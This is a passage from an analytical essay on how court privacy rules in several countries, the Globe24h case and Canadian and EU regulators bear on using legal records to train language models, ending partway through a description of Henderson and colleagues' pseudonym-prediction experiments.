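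The Social Security estimate is probably too high, because two programs had already checked the archive for these numbers. CourtListener, which hosts the archive, runs a filter to remove Social Security numbers that filers failed to redact. Henderson and colleagues then ran their own check with Presidio, Microsoft's tool for finding personal details. They describe using it only for Social Security numbers, so most of the birth dates may well still be there. They do recommend removing birth dates from training data, and say that doing so is "virtually always appropriate" in any country.

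They did not redact their own collection further because some courts ask anyone who republishes their decisions to make sure the text is accurate, and automatic redaction makes mistakes. A program that removed every name would blank out a reference to *Brown v. Board of Education*. This is a good argument against deleting all names, but a much weaker one against reducing a birth date to the year.

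### When the government does the redacting

The Justice Department's release of its files on the financier and sex offender Jeffrey Epstein suggests that government departments are no better at redaction than the lawyers and litigants who redact most court filings. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the department posted some 3.5 million pages, 2,000 videos and 180,000 images on 30 January 2026. A new law required the release, and the department had to remove the victims' names first. It had lists of names from the victims' lawyers and had spent weeks on the redactions.

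Within three days of releasing files related to Jeffrey Epstein, the US Justice Department had withdrawn several thousand documents and other items, blaming "technical or human error". *Government says it's fixing thousands of documents in Epstein-related files* (Sisak, Neumeister and Marcelo, 2026) describes several kinds of failure. In some files, a reader could double-click on a redaction to reveal the text underneath. In others, the department had blacked out a name in one copy of a document but left it visible in another. An interview transcript included a jail worker's full Social Security number and date of birth.

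The deputy attorney general, Todd Blanche, said that the errors affected about 0.001 per cent of the material. If he meant pages, that would be 35. The next day, the department withdrew thousands of documents, though it said only that they might identify victims. The Wall Street Journal looked for the full names of 47 victims and found 43 of them unredacted, according to To Vima's *Epstein files release exposes names of at least 43 victims*. A tiny share of the pages can expose nearly everyone the redactions were supposed to protect, so the Center's figure of one document in a thousand should also be read with caution.

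The department also seems to have hidden too much. ABC News' *Lawmakers who reviewed unredacted Epstein files blast DOJ over blacked-out names* (2026) reports that members of Congress from both parties read the originals and said the department had wrongly blacked out some passages. The Associated Press' *House Oversight Committee criticizes Trump administration over release of Epstein records* (2026) reports that in November the Republican-led committee criticised the administration for botching the release.

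This release was unusually large and contentious, so its error rate is a poor guide to ordinary court files, but the same technical failures could happen anywhere. The department now takes a document down when a victim reports it and aims to post a corrected version within 24 to 36 hours. That correction would not reach a training corpus built from pages crawled on the first weekend, which would still contain the victim's name. If the corpus builder later added the corrected version and removed near-duplicates, the software might keep the copy with the name and discard the redacted one.

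### Which rules to take from the records

Developers should work from the text of the rules, not from court records, when handling Social Security numbers, account numbers and birth dates. The rules are short and a program can apply most of them directly, while the records mix correct redactions with breaches, waivers and exempt documents. Developers can also ignore the exemptions, because software can redact old files with little effort.

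Handling children's names requires both the rule and court documents. The rule covers how to replace a name, and the documents contain many examples, such as references to a custody dispute, that could help a program work out who is a child.

The rules allow full names in Social Security and immigration opinions, and most judges print them. A developer should instead follow the committee's advice for people in these cases, and should say openly that this follows the courts' stated preference rather than their usual practice.

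The records are most useful for pseudonyms that a judge has to approve. No rule lists the cases in which an adult may sue as Jane Doe, so the decisions are the main evidence. Sealing orders are less reliable because courts apply the law on sealing more loosely than it is written. *Court-Sealed Documents* (ELS Blog, 2026), a summary of research by Engstrom and others, quotes their description of that law as "famously strict, at least on paper". A model trained on sealing orders would learn the looser practice and withhold more than the law allows.

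## Where do legal systems disagree, and whose rule should a corpus follow?

American court opinions normally name the people involved, while German ones normally omit their names. A multilingual pretraining corpus will contain both kinds, along with news stories and forum posts about the same sorts of people. A developer who wants to borrow disclosure norms therefore has to decide which country's to follow.

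Henderson and colleagues compared five systems. In outline, they reported the following:

| System | Parties in civil cases | People convicted of crimes | Young offenders' records |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal courts | Named | Named; federal convictions stay public | Confidential |
| US agencies | Mostly unnamed | Not applicable | Protected in practice, though no statute requires it |
| Germany | Unnamed | Records expire after a set time | Closed to the public |
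| China | Named, except in some kinds of case | Named | Exempt from disclosure |
| Canada | Named, unless a judge seals the case | Named; records can close after good behaviour | Confidential |

The Chinese entries describe the position in 2016, so a developer should check current practice before relying on them. For criminal filings, the paper's appendix cites the bankruptcy rule but gives roughly the limits in the criminal rule. The German entries on convictions contradict each other, and both differ from the German statute. In the summary table, records become confidential three to five years after the sentence ends, while in the appendix most expire five years after the sentence ends or three years after the person dies.

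### Children and numbers

The five systems agree most about protecting children and personal identifiers. According to the paper, nearly all of them hide the identity of minors, and none normally lets anyone publish account numbers, identity numbers or birth dates in full. A developer can apply these rules to text from any country, because a model learns almost nothing useful from a stranger's account number. The harder task is recognizing each country's formats. A filter written for nine-digit American social security numbers would miss French ones, which have 15 digits and begin with the holder's sex and year and month of birth.

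France, which the paper did not cover, is a partial exception. The *Rapport sur l'évolution de l'open data des décisions de justice* (2025), written for the justice minister by a working group chaired by Daniel Ludet, sets out the current law. Only the names of private individuals must be removed automatically before a ruling goes online. An address or birth date is removed if the judge decides that it would threaten somebody's safety or privacy. The American rule is almost the reverse, since filers must shorten birth dates and account numbers but can leave adults' names in unless a judge orders otherwise.

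The working group proposed adding addresses, place names, dates such as birth dates, and strings of characters that directly identify a person to the automatic list. That would bring France into line with the paper's common core.

### The names of the parties

German courts can remove more than names. In *Urheberrechtsverstoß durch Filesharing* (2017), the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) ruled in a case about a computer game shared online without permission. The published text refers to the two sides only as the claimant and the defendant, and it shortens the game's title to "O.", presumably because the full title would identify the company. But it keeps the dates and docket numbers of the lower courts' rulings, so the paper's statement that German judgments omit "all identifying information" is a little too strong.

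Austria's Supreme Court, the OGH (2018), took a lighter approach in a dispute between two private parties. It replaced their names with initials and asterisks but kept the academic title of one of them, a university professor. Anyone in the same field could probably guess who it was. The court was deciding whether to delete an earlier ruling in the dispute from the justice system's public database, and it left the ruling there.

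France publishes court rulings on a very large scale and anonymizes them. Its courts used to publish a selection of rulings that mattered to lawyers, but a 2016 law committed them to publishing nearly all rulings free of charge. By July 2025 about 1.3 million were available on Judilibre, the database of the Cour de cassation (the highest court for civil and criminal cases), and Ludet's working group expected the number added to reach nearly two million a year. Software removes the names, and staff check rulings that are important or sensitive, or where the software may have made a mistake.

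A minister's written answer to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, describes two levels of protection. The names of parties and third parties are always removed, and other identifying details are removed where necessary. Anyone affected can later ask a judge of the Cour de cassation to change the redactions.

French trials are still public. The data protection authority, CNIL, describes public hearings and access to judgments as fundamental guarantees under the European Convention on Human Rights. France applies different rules to the trial and to the later online publication. American courts made a similar distinction for Social Security files, but chose the opposite remedy, leaving the names in and limiting who could read the files online.

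One serious argument for publishing names is that they help outsiders check on the courts. If a judge kept ruling in favour of a business partner, a reader could discover it only from text that named them both. But most readers of a judgment want to know what the law is and how the judge applied it, and they can learn that from a text that says "the defendant" instead of a name. That is also most of what a language model can usefully learn from an obscure ruling, so the European approach seems to suit training data better than the American one, at least where the people involved are private individuals.

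Removing names doesn't guarantee anonymity, since the remaining facts may still identify someone. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (Deußer, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of whether language models could identify people in Swiss court rulings. The researchers found the risk low for rulings that the courts had anonymised well, but expected that it might grow, and models have improved a great deal since then.

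### How long a conviction stays public

Rules on when criminal records expire are harder to borrow, because they depend on time as well as on the text. Germany has the most detailed rules. The Federal Office of Justice reports in *The Federal Central Criminal Register* that the register holds entries on about 6.3 million people. Employers and neighbours cannot search it, but people can apply for a certificate of conduct about themselves to show an employer. Courts, prosecutors and certain other authorities can see more than the certificate contains.

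Morgenstern (2019) accordingly distinguishes a conviction's entry in the register from its inclusion in the certificate. It normally disappears from the certificate first. For somebody with a single conviction, the main periods are:

| Sentence | Time until it leaves the certificate | Time until it is due for deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Fine of up to 90 daily rates (roughly 90 days' income) | Not included at all | 5 years |
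| Suspended prison sentence of between three months and a year | 3 years | 10 years |
| Most other prison sentences | 5 years plus the length of the sentence | 15 years plus the length of the sentence |
| More than a year in prison for certain sexual offences | 10 years plus the length of the sentence | 20 years plus the length of the sentence |
| Life imprisonment | No limit, unless a court remits the rest of the sentence | No limit |

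The deletion period starts on the day of the first judgment, even if the person appeals. The Office removes an entry a year after it becomes due for deletion. A new conviction can keep an old one in the register, because normally none can be deleted until all of them qualify. The Office also removes entries for people over 90, and it removes a dead person's entries three years after it receives official notice of the death.

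These periods explain some of the confusion in the Stanford comparison. The "3-5 years" in its summary table resembles the time limits for the certificate, and the three years after death is broadly correct. But both versions suggest that the public can read the record until it expires, when the register is closed to them from the start. According to the appendix, young offenders' convictions also stay out of the federal data unless the sentence exceeds a year, but the statute sets a deletion period for youth sentences of up to a year, so the register must contain those too.

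The German system is meant to help people return to ordinary life. The government's original bill to the Bundestag proposed to shorten the disclosure periods considerably and to widen convicted people's right to keep quiet about their past. Once a conviction no longer has to appear on the certificate, the person may tell an employer that they have no previous convictions. After the deletion date, with some exceptions, nobody may use the conviction against them in legal dealings.

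Other countries have reached different compromises. Austria deletes criminal-record data two years after a conviction is spent, under JUSLINE's *§ 12 StrG Aufbewahrung und Löschung von Strafregisterdaten*. Canada lets people have most criminal records suspended, a form of sealing, after a period of good behaviour. American federal courts almost never remove a criminal case from the public record.

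A developer could not apply the German periods exactly. Suppose a local news story from 2009 reports a man's conviction for burglary. To know whether the conviction has expired, the developer would need to know his full sentence and any later convictions, which are recorded in a register that developers cannot access. The best available substitute would be a cruder rule, such as masking the names of private individuals in reports of convictions more than 15 years old, which would protect some people too late and others too early.

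### The names of judges

Published French rulings normally include the judges' names, but French law bans anyone from reusing the identity data of judges or court clerks with "the purpose or effect" of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting how they do their work. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale contains this wording and the criminal penalties for breaking the ban. A French researcher who used the Federal Judicial Center's count of full names in immigration opinions as a model for ranking individual French judges could face prosecution.

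The word "effect" could matter to people who train language models. A developer may have no interest in profiling judges, but a model trained on thousands of rulings with the judges' names attached might become fairly good at predicting how one of them would decide a custody dispute. It is unclear whether this would count as a prohibited effect. Removing judges' names from French rulings before training would largely avoid the problem, and it would cost little, because French lawyers don't need the judge's name to find a case. (A separate French rule, which *Les institutions judiciaires* describes, allows reuse of rulings only if the processing does not make people identifiable again.)

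Ludet's working group wanted to go further, and agreed almost unanimously that the courts should remove the names of judges and clerks before publishing a ruling. The group was responding to insults and threats against named judges, mostly on social media. At present, a judge who wants to be anonymous has to apply individually and give reasons. The national bar council opposed hiding judges' names, but said that if they were hidden, lawyers' names should be too, and the group accepted this.

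The group also proposed removing company names, partly because of generative AI. The president of the commercial chamber of the Cour de cassation had warned that such systems could help foreign competitors by combining the facts in commercial rulings into a detailed map of French companies, including their weaknesses. He was particularly worried about bankruptcy cases.

This is a problem for the argument that developers can rely on a court's decision to publish. The French legislature set the current rules in 2016 and 2019, before chatbots were widely used, and officials began to reconsider them partly because of what AI systems can do with published rulings. A developer who assumes that the privacy risks of those rulings have already been weighed is relying on a judgement that did not take products like theirs into account.

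Publishers, software companies and researchers would lose information under the new rules, so the group suggested letting them obtain fuller versions of the rulings through a paid contract with the Cour de cassation that would set conditions on reuse. A court could then give a developer more text than it gives the public, while making the developer responsible for protecting it. But open corpora would have to use the less complete public version, unless their builders could sign a contract that let them redistribute the text.

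### One criminal appeal in five countries

Suppose that Martin Keller, a hospital nurse with no earlier convictions, steals painkillers from his ward. A court gives him a suspended prison sentence of eight months, or the local equivalent, and he appeals and loses. Keller and his case are invented. If nobody asked for special treatment, the published appeal ruling would refer to him as follows:

| Country | Keller in the text | How later rulings would cite the case |
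|---|---|---|
| United States (federal courts) | Martin Keller | *United States v. Keller* |
| Canada | Martin Keller | *R. v. Keller* |
| France | Name removed | By date and appeal number |
| Germany | The defendant | By date and docket number |
| Austria | Initials and asterisks | By docket number |

In France, the timing would depend on the court. The Cour de cassation already publishes its criminal rulings, while the lower criminal courts were due to start by the end of 2026.

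The countries would also treat his record differently. In Germany, the conviction would leave his certificate three years after the trial, and he could then apply for nursing jobs as a person without previous convictions. The conviction would be due for deletion after ten years and deleted after eleven. In Canada, he could have his record suspended after a period of good behaviour, but the appeal ruling is a separate document and would still have his name in its title unless somebody removed it. In the United States, both the federal conviction and the ruling would normally stay public for the rest of his life.

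A model trained on all five versions could learn Keller's name from two of them, and about the ward and the painkillers from any of them. A German news story with his full name would also expose him, since the court's redactions and the register's time limits don't change what is on a newspaper's website.

### Four ways to choose

The simplest policy is to follow the disclosure rule of each document's source, as the Pile of Law does. Under this policy, American rulings keep their names and German rulings stay anonymous.

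Under this policy, Keller's privacy depends on where he was tried. The policy also gives no answer for most of the web, because no court has reviewed an ordinary web page. If a French blogger writes about an American trial on a site hosted in Ireland, it is hard to know which country counts as the source. The Pile of Law has only 42 rulings from the European Court of Human Rights, so its policy of deferring to the source mostly means following American law.

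Developers could instead use the US court rules as a minimum, as Henderson and colleagues recommend. They would apply the American list to every document, whatever its origin, and leave any stricter redactions in place. This takes little effort, works on web pages, and would have improved on common practice in 2022. But it does not help Keller or anyone else whose problem is that their name appears next to a conviction or an illness.

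Calling the American rules a "floor" is also slightly misleading, because not every country builds on them. The French statute has a different list of details to remove automatically, which includes names but not birth dates. A developer who wanted a minimum that respected both countries' rules would have to combine the two lists, and therefore remove the names of private litigants, which American law normally keeps public.

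A developer who followed the strictest rule on every point would go through every jurisdiction's records and remove old convictions and the names of parties, and perhaps those of judges and companies. Henderson and colleagues cite earlier researchers who argued for redacting all names, and note that this would match German practice. Redacting them would also break American case citations, which is one reason Henderson and colleagues left the names in the Pile of Law.

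The same policy does far less damage to German text, because German courts have already removed the parties' names and lawyers cite cases by number. The problem arises only in countries where cases are named after people. Lawyers use the name *United States v. Keller* to identify a ruling, but anyone who reads it also learns that Keller was prosecuted, and no filter can hide that fact while keeping the citation usable.

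Consistent labels would help a little. Deußer and colleagues describe ANOPPI, a tool for Finnish legal texts that replaces each person's name with its own label throughout. If a developer did this across a whole corpus, a model could still learn which rulings relied on which others. But people will ask about *Brown v. Board of Education* by name. A more promising compromise would be to keep the names of cases that many later rulings cite and mask the rest. This would preserve *Brown* and hide most people like Keller, though a few private individuals with famous cases would stay exposed. The strictest rule would also hurt uses outside the law, because a model trained on text without names could not tell a voter which local officials had taken bribes.

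The fourth option is to follow the rule of the place where people use the model. This has some appeal because a German user would get answers that respect German expectations. But a developer usually trains one model and offers it in many countries, so it would have to train a separate model for each set of rules, or train on everything and filter the answers by the user's location. Location filters are easy to evade, and they don't work once people can download the model and run it themselves. They can also fail to protect the person being asked about. If Keller lives in Munich and somebody in Detroit asks about him, American rules would apply to the answer, although the harm would be to Keller's life in Germany.

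No single policy works for all of a corpus, so the choice should depend on the type of text:

- For account numbers, identity numbers, birth dates and children's names, a developer should follow the strictest rule, because it removes so little of value.
- For court rulings, the rule of the source is a reasonable default, with extra masking for private individuals in rulings that other courts rarely cite.
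- For ordinary web pages, where no court or agency has made a decision, the developer has to choose a country's approach to names and convictions.

The last category is by far the largest in most corpora, and the law gives the least guidance on it. Henderson and colleagues suggest starting with the jurisdiction whose trade-offs match the developer's own values. But borrowing from the law was appealing because public bodies, not developers, would decide how to balance privacy against openness. A company can cite American law if it wants to keep names, or German law if it wants to remove them. Either way, the company has made the important decision itself, so it should publish that decision and its reasons, as a court would.

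## If a record is lawfully public, may it be used for training?

When a court posts a judgment online, it has decided that the public may read it, but it has usually not considered whether a company may copy it, along with a few million others, to build a product. The Pile of Law proposal can make these look like one decision, but the law in some countries clearly separates them.

Henderson and colleagues recognize part of the problem. They point out that birth dates must be shortened even if they are already public, and that a judge may keep a file sealed even if some of its contents are known.

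When they defend their own collection, however, they rely heavily on the fact that the records were already published. They write that consent is "implicit in each subset" because of the licence or legal standard under which each source was released. For lawsuits, they argue that litigants have ample notice. But a litigant can know that a court will publish a judgment without knowing what strangers will do with it, and a Canadian case was decided on that difference.

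### The Globe24h case

In 2013 Sebastian Radulescu, who ran a website called Globe24h.com from Romania, began republishing Canadian court and tribunal decisions. Anyone could already read them free on sites such as CanLII, a non-profit database funded by Canada's law societies. But CanLII and most Canadian courts ask search engines not to index their decisions, on the advice of the national council of judges, so people can find a decision by searching for a name on the site but not through an ordinary web search. Radulescu let search engines index his copies, so people who typed a neighbour's name into Google could find the neighbour's divorce or bankruptcy.

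The privacy commissioner received 49 complaints and CanLII received more than 150. One complaint concerned a ruling about an HIV-positive woman whose husband was sponsoring her to come to Canada. Radulescu would remove a decision for a fee, which at various times was 19 euros for removal within three days, 120 euros within 12 hours, or 200 euros per decision. Free removal could take six months.

The applicant in the Federal Court case *A.T. v. Globe24h.com* (2017) had found a labour board decision about a dispute with his former employer. He did not mind that the board had published it, but he objected to how easily his next employer could come across it. According to the commissioner, the other complainants generally understood that the decisions about them would be published, so they had the kind of notice that Henderson and colleagues describe. But they had not expected the decisions to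 appear in a casual search.

Canada's federal privacy statute, known as PIPEDA, normally requires a business to get people's consent before collecting or using their personal information. An exception covers publicly available information, which can include court records, but the use must "relate directly to the purpose for which the information appears" in the record. Justice Mosley held that Radulescu's use did not. Canadian judgments contain names because courts work in the open, and Radulescu's business had nothing to do with that. The judge thought the business might even discourage people from going to court.

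Radulescu also claimed to be a journalist, which would have exempted him from the statute. The judge rejected this because Radulescu added no commentary or analysis and mainly wanted people to pay for removal. The court ordered him to take down the Canadian decisions that contained personal information and to have them removed from search engines' caches. He also had to pay damages, according to *Canada's Federal Court awards damages against a foreign website*, a summary by the law firm Gowling WLG. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the site appeared to be offline about a month later.

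A developer could fairly object that this was an easy case. Radulescu charged people to undo a harm he had caused, and he did not turn up to defend himself. A language model has no index of names, and its maker does not sell removals. These differences would help a developer show that its purpose was reasonable, which the statute also requires.

It would help less with the exception for public records, which depends on how the new use relates to the original one. A man's name appears in a labour decision so that the public can see how the board treated him. Teaching a model to write e-mails and code is not directly connected to that purpose. A tool that helps tenants find eviction rulings has a better claim to the exception, since courts publish rulings partly so that people can learn the law. Under this test, two companies could train on the same judgments and only one could rely on the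 exception.

American agencies respond differently when people worry that online records make them too easy to find. According to the appendix to the Pile of Law paper, the Department of Labor's appeals board has avoided using injured workers' names in its online decisions since August 2006, because some workers complained that people could find their cases too easily. The department says no law requires this. The securities regulator, by contrast, tells people who find old enforcement orders when searching for their own names that it does not remove such material on request.

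### Canadian regulators on training

Nine years after the Globe24h ruling, Canadian regulators applied similar reasoning to language models. *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta, covers GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind the early versions of ChatGPT. More than 99 per cent of the text in the first stage of their training came from publicly accessible websites.

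The regulators distinguished "publicly accessible" information, which anyone can reach, from "publicly available" information, a legal category that the regulations under each statute define. Most of what OpenAI had scraped was only publicly accessible. Social media profiles, for example, are not "publicly available" under the federal rules, even if anyone can view them. The federal rules do list court records, but these must still pass the test that Radulescu failed.

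OpenAI argued that people expect less privacy for what they post openly, and that it could reasonably assume unrestricted text had been lawfully published. It cited an Alberta court's statement that people who post without privacy settings expect search engines to find their posts. The regulators accepted that adults may expect less privacy in that situation. But they noted that much of the personal information online comes from third parties, and that people who posted years ago could not have foreseen a technology that did not yet exist. They found that OpenAI collected too much personal information and lacked valid consent.

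The second point applies fairly strongly to litigants. A defendant in a 1998 eviction case did not choose to post anything, and she could hardly have known then that her court record might be used to train language models.

The regulators disagreed about what should follow. The federal commissioner now accepts that OpenAI can rely on implied consent for future models, partly because the public knows more about how companies train AI, and partly because OpenAI has a new tool that masks the names and contact details of private individuals before training. The regulators relied on OpenAI's description of the tool because the company did not let them examine its systems. British Columbia and Alberta considered the matter unresolved. Their statutes recognise unspoken consent only in specific circumstances, such as when people hand over information for an obvious purpose, or receive a notice and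 have a chance to refuse, and greater public awareness of AI does not meet those conditions.

Quebec has an exception for journalistic, historical and genealogical material that serves to inform the public. Its regulator accepted that the exception might cover datasets licensed from newspapers, but not everything OpenAI had gathered from the web.

The federal position is the most favourable of these to developers, but it still depends on masking. The commissioner's reasons for allowing training assume that the developer will try to remove private litigants' full names, even if a Canadian judge printed them deliberately.

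### When European law applies

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data even when it is public. Henderson and colleagues discuss it briefly, writing that it applies only to those "monitoring the behavior of individuals in the EU". They add that their European court material comes from the European Court of Human Rights, and that the court must already have complied with the relevant provisions.

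Both points are weak. Monitoring is only one of the grounds on which the regulation applies under Article 3. The regulation also covers organisations established in the EU, wherever they process data, and organisations elsewhere that process data in connection with offering goods or services to people in the EU. A university in California that releases a research dataset may well fall outside all of these grounds, but a company in Paris that trains a model on the dataset is covered, and an American company that sells the resulting chatbot to people in the EU would struggle to argue that it isn't.

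The Court of Human Rights is not an EU body, and its compliance with its own rules would not cover anyone else's copying. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, takes the same view of scraped data in general. Its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) treat the organisation that gathers a dataset and the developer that later trains on it as each responsible, in principle, for their own processing. A developer therefore cannot rely on the claim that the Pile of Law's sources had already filtered the data.

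The guidelines are a draft, on which the EDPB took public comments until 30 October 2026. They do not forbid scraping. The board thinks that developers will rarely be able to rely on consent, since they have no contact with the people concerned, and it says that putting information on an open web page does not amount to consent. Private developers usually rely on "legitimate interest" instead, which has three conditions:

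- the developer has a lawful, real and clearly stated interest;
- it needs the personal data to pursue that interest;
- the interests and rights of the people in the data do not outweigh it.

The board had already accepted in a December 2024 opinion that developing a conversational assistant can be a legitimate interest. It also warned there that scraping without enough safeguards can seriously affect people, because developers indiscriminately collect large amounts of data about many individuals.

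For court rulings, the hardest condition to meet is probably showing that training requires personal data. If a model can learn German law from judgments that omit the parties' names, it is hard to argue that learning American law requires the name of every private litigant, except those in well-known case names.

The EDPB's draft also weakens the argument from notice. A developer that cannot contact people individually must at least publish an explanation of what it collects and from where. But the EDPB adds that meeting these duties does not by itself mean that people can reasonably expect the processing. If a developer's own notice about training is not enough to create that expectation, a court's general practice of publishing judgments is unlikely to be.

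### Illnesses and convictions

Court records are full of the two kinds of information that the GDPR protects most strictly. One is the "special categories", which include health, religion and sexual orientation. An organisation may process these only if it qualifies for a specific exception and also has a basis such as legitimate interest. The EDPB suggests some leeway for "incidental and residual" collection if the developer has taken measures to keep such data out and to stop the model from spreading it. The EDPB takes this idea from a ruling by the EU's highest court about search engines.

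That might help a developer whose general web crawl picks up a few medical details by accident. It would help much less if the developer deliberately downloaded disability appeals, since nearly all of them describe somebody's illness. Removing names helps, but the regulation still applies if someone could reasonably identify the person from the remaining facts.

The other kind is data about criminal convictions and offences. Under Article 10, an organisation may process it only under the control of an official authority, or where EU or national law authorises the processing and provides safeguards. A legitimate interest is not enough on its own. Suppose a company in Lyon trains a model on American criminal appeals, including *United States v. Keller*, the invented case of the nurse who stole painkillers. Because the company is in France, the GDPR covers its processing of data about Americans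 too. The company therefore needs authorisation from EU or French law, even though an American court lawfully published the nurse's name and conviction.

The board's practical advice conflicts when applied to a family court's database, which is an official source but also holds sensitive data. For accuracy, the board recommends official and well-maintained sources, such as a government registry, over second-hand copies. To limit what developers collect, it also recommends leaving out sites that by their nature hold sensitive data, such as data about children or people's finances. The sensible reading is probably that a developer who merely wants more text should leave family rulings out, but one who needs them should get them from the court.

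### What publishers allow

Publishers attach conditions of their own. Henderson and colleagues recorded the terms for each source when they assembled the Pile of Law in 2022, and the terms for court material varied a good deal:

| Source | Terms in 2022 |
|---|---|
| US court opinions and filings | Public domain |
| Appeal courts of Ontario and British Columbia | Reproduction allowed; British Columbia asks for care over accuracy |
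| European Court of Human Rights | Free for non-commercial use; commercial use needs written permission |
| BAILII (British and Irish judgments) | No storing of judgments or search results |

The last of these is one reason the collection is so American. It excludes BAILII's judgments, although anyone could read them online.

Court records described as "public domain" can also contain copyrighted work. In a copyright dispute over a parody of Dr. Seuss, the exhibits included entire books. Filing a book with a court does not end its copyright. The authors advise leaving the docket material out of training if the model might produce competing books, or if the developer works in a country without an equivalent of America's fair use rule.

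CanLII has acted to enforce its conditions. In late 2012 it noticed bulk downloading through a Romanian internet provider and blocked all of that provider's customers. It later traced the decisions on Globe24h to its own site. In November 2024 it sued Caseway AI, which sells legal research and document review by subscription. Singh (2024), in *CanLII sues AI-based legal research platform for alleged data scraping*, reports that the central allegation was that Caseway had downloaded more than 3.5 million records in bulk. Goodmans IP (2026) notes that CanLII's claims were for breach of its terms of use and of copyright. CanLII was therefore suing to protect its database, which makes the case quite different from the one against Radulescu, where A.T. was protecting his reputation.

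The two sides settled in March 2026, so the dispute produced no ruling on whether free access to a collection of judgments includes a right to copy all of it. *CanLII settles copyright infringement suit with AI legal assistant Caseway AI* (So, 2026) reports that the terms are confidential. A ruling for either side would have done little for the people named in the records, because even if CanLII had sold Caseway a licence, the copies would still have included their names.

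Technical signals are an easier way for a publisher to state its wishes. A website can post a small file, robots.txt, that lists the pages automated visitors should avoid. The EDPB wants developers to exclude sites whose publishers clearly oppose scraping, whether through this file or through tests that only humans can pass. It adds that the lack of such a file does not count as consent from the people whose data is on the site, so a developer should still assess privacy when there is no file.

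### What the text does not show

A.T.'s labour board decision shows how these conditions can get lost. Suppose a crawler that obeyed every robots.txt file had collected Canadian pages in 2015. It would have skipped the lawfully published copy on CanLII, because CanLII had asked not to be indexed, and collected the copy on Globe24h, whose owner welcomed crawlers. A corpus built from that crawl would contain only the copy that a court later ordered offline.

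No filter that reads only the text could catch this, since the two copies have the same words. Such a filter would also miss publication bans. CanLII told Radulescu in 2014 that a judge had ordered anonymity for the parties in one of the decisions on his site. He replied with his removal procedure and the fee, and the names were still there more than two years later. To someone assembling a corpus, the decision would have looked like any other Canadian ruling in which the court was willing to publish the names.

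A developer can reduce this problem by recording where, when and on what terms it obtained each document, taking judgments from courts or publishers that permit copying, and checking later whether the source has changed or withdrawn those judgments. For documents with no reliable history, the best fallback is to mask the names of private individuals. This would address much of what concerned the Canadian court and the European regulators, and it works on unofficial copies as well as official ones. But masking would not allow commercial use of documents under a non-commercial licence, or make the Dr. Seuss exhibits free to use.

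## Can a model learn privacy rules from legal text?

In 2022 Henderson and colleagues ran three small case studies to see whether a model could learn from past decisions when to hide a name or another detail. They describe these as demonstrations meant to set a research agenda. Their models were from the BERT family, which predicts missing words and cannot follow written instructions, so a developer could teach them a rule only through examples. With current models, a developer can also state the rule in writing.

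### Initials in immigration appeals

The Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the US Justice Department, reviews the rulings of immigration judges and publishes some of its decisions as precedents. Some precedents name the applicant, and others use initials, as in "Matter of A-B-C-". The researchers split the cases into paragraphs and labelled each paragraph "pseudonym" or "no pseudonym" based on the header of its case. They masked words that referred to the applicant, such as "respondent" and "appellant". Then they trained DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, to predict the label from the rest of the paragraph.

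On the validation set, the model reached an F1 score of about 80 per cent. F1 combines precision, P (the share of the model's "pseudonym" predictions that were right), with recall, R (the share of pseudonymous paragraphs that it found). It equals 2PR / (P + R), so it is high only when both P and R are high.

The score is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give the share of paragraphs that came from pseudonymous cases. If it was two thirds, a program that always answered "pseudonym" would have perfect recall, a precision of two thirds and an F1 of 80 per cent. But the task was also harder than it sounds, because a paragraph about filing deadlines got the same label as one about torture from the same case.

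The researchers tested which facts affected the model's recommendations by taking short professional biographies, removing the names and pronouns, and adding an opening sentence that described the person as an asylum seeker or refugee, a torture victim, a non-violent offender, or a violent offender. Mentions of asylum or torture made the model more likely to recommend a pseudonym, and mentions of crime made it less likely. Henderson and colleagues note that this fits a federal regulation, 8 CFR 208.6, which restricts disclosure of information about asylum and torture claims but permits it where a criminal proceeding is involved.

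This is the most encouraging of the three results because the model had learned only from cases, not from the regulation. But anyone building a filter could have read the regulation. Learning from cases would add more if it revealed a norm that no rule contains.

In a second analysis, the researchers used a statistical method to find the 100 terms most indicative of pseudonyms. They controlled for the year of the decision because some privacy standards had changed over time. They dropped terms that occurred in only one case, read the rest in context and sorted them into groups. One group concerned mental competency, or a person's ability to stand trial. The paper cites no regulation that requires initials in such cases, so the board may have been protecting vulnerable people out of habit. Another group concerned criminal proceedings and included words such as "building" and "occupied", which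 came from discussions of burglary. This conflicts with the earlier finding that mentions of crime made the classifier less likely to predict a pseudonym, and the paper doesn't reconcile the two results.

Many of the words that predicted pseudonyms would cause errors in a filter used outside immigration law. "Money" was predictive because people had threatened applicants to extort it, "promised" because applicants had made promises to the extortionists, and "poor" because of conditions in the applicants' home countries. None of these words signals danger on a web page about mortgages. General legal terms were also predictive, which the researchers took as evidence of confounding, where a word is associated with pseudonyms merely because it is common in the kinds of case that use them.

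The data are also limited. The collection has about 2,200 of these decisions, including some by the Attorney General. They are public because they settle a point of law, not because they are typical. Each label records only that the board used initials, not that a name would have put anyone at risk. Federal district judges would usually have printed the same person's full name.

The biography test has a related weakness. It treats leaning towards hiding the name of anyone described as a refugee as a success, even when the person is as famous as Albert Einstein. The board's decisions probably include very few people who are famous or have chosen to tell their story in public, so a model can't learn from those decisions when to leave a refugee's name visible.

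### Guessing "Jane Doe"

In the second case study, Henderson and colleagues compared two language models instead of training a classifier. One was an ordinary BERT, and the other was a model of the same size that they had trained from scratch on about 30 GB of the Pile of Law. If the legal model had learned when courts use pseudonyms, it should assign "Jane Doe" a higher probability than BERT did in passages where a court had used that name.

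The researchers collected about 500 paragraphs from court opinions in which somebody appears as Jane Doe or Jane Roe. For each passage they made 100 alternative versions with other names, drawn at random according to how common each was in the 1990 US census. They then measured how natural each version looked to each model. The standard way to do this is to hide one word at a time, note the probability that the model gives to the correct word, and add up the logarithms. For a sentence S with words w₁ to wₙ:

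score(S) = log P(w₁ | the other words) + … + log P(wₙ | the other words)

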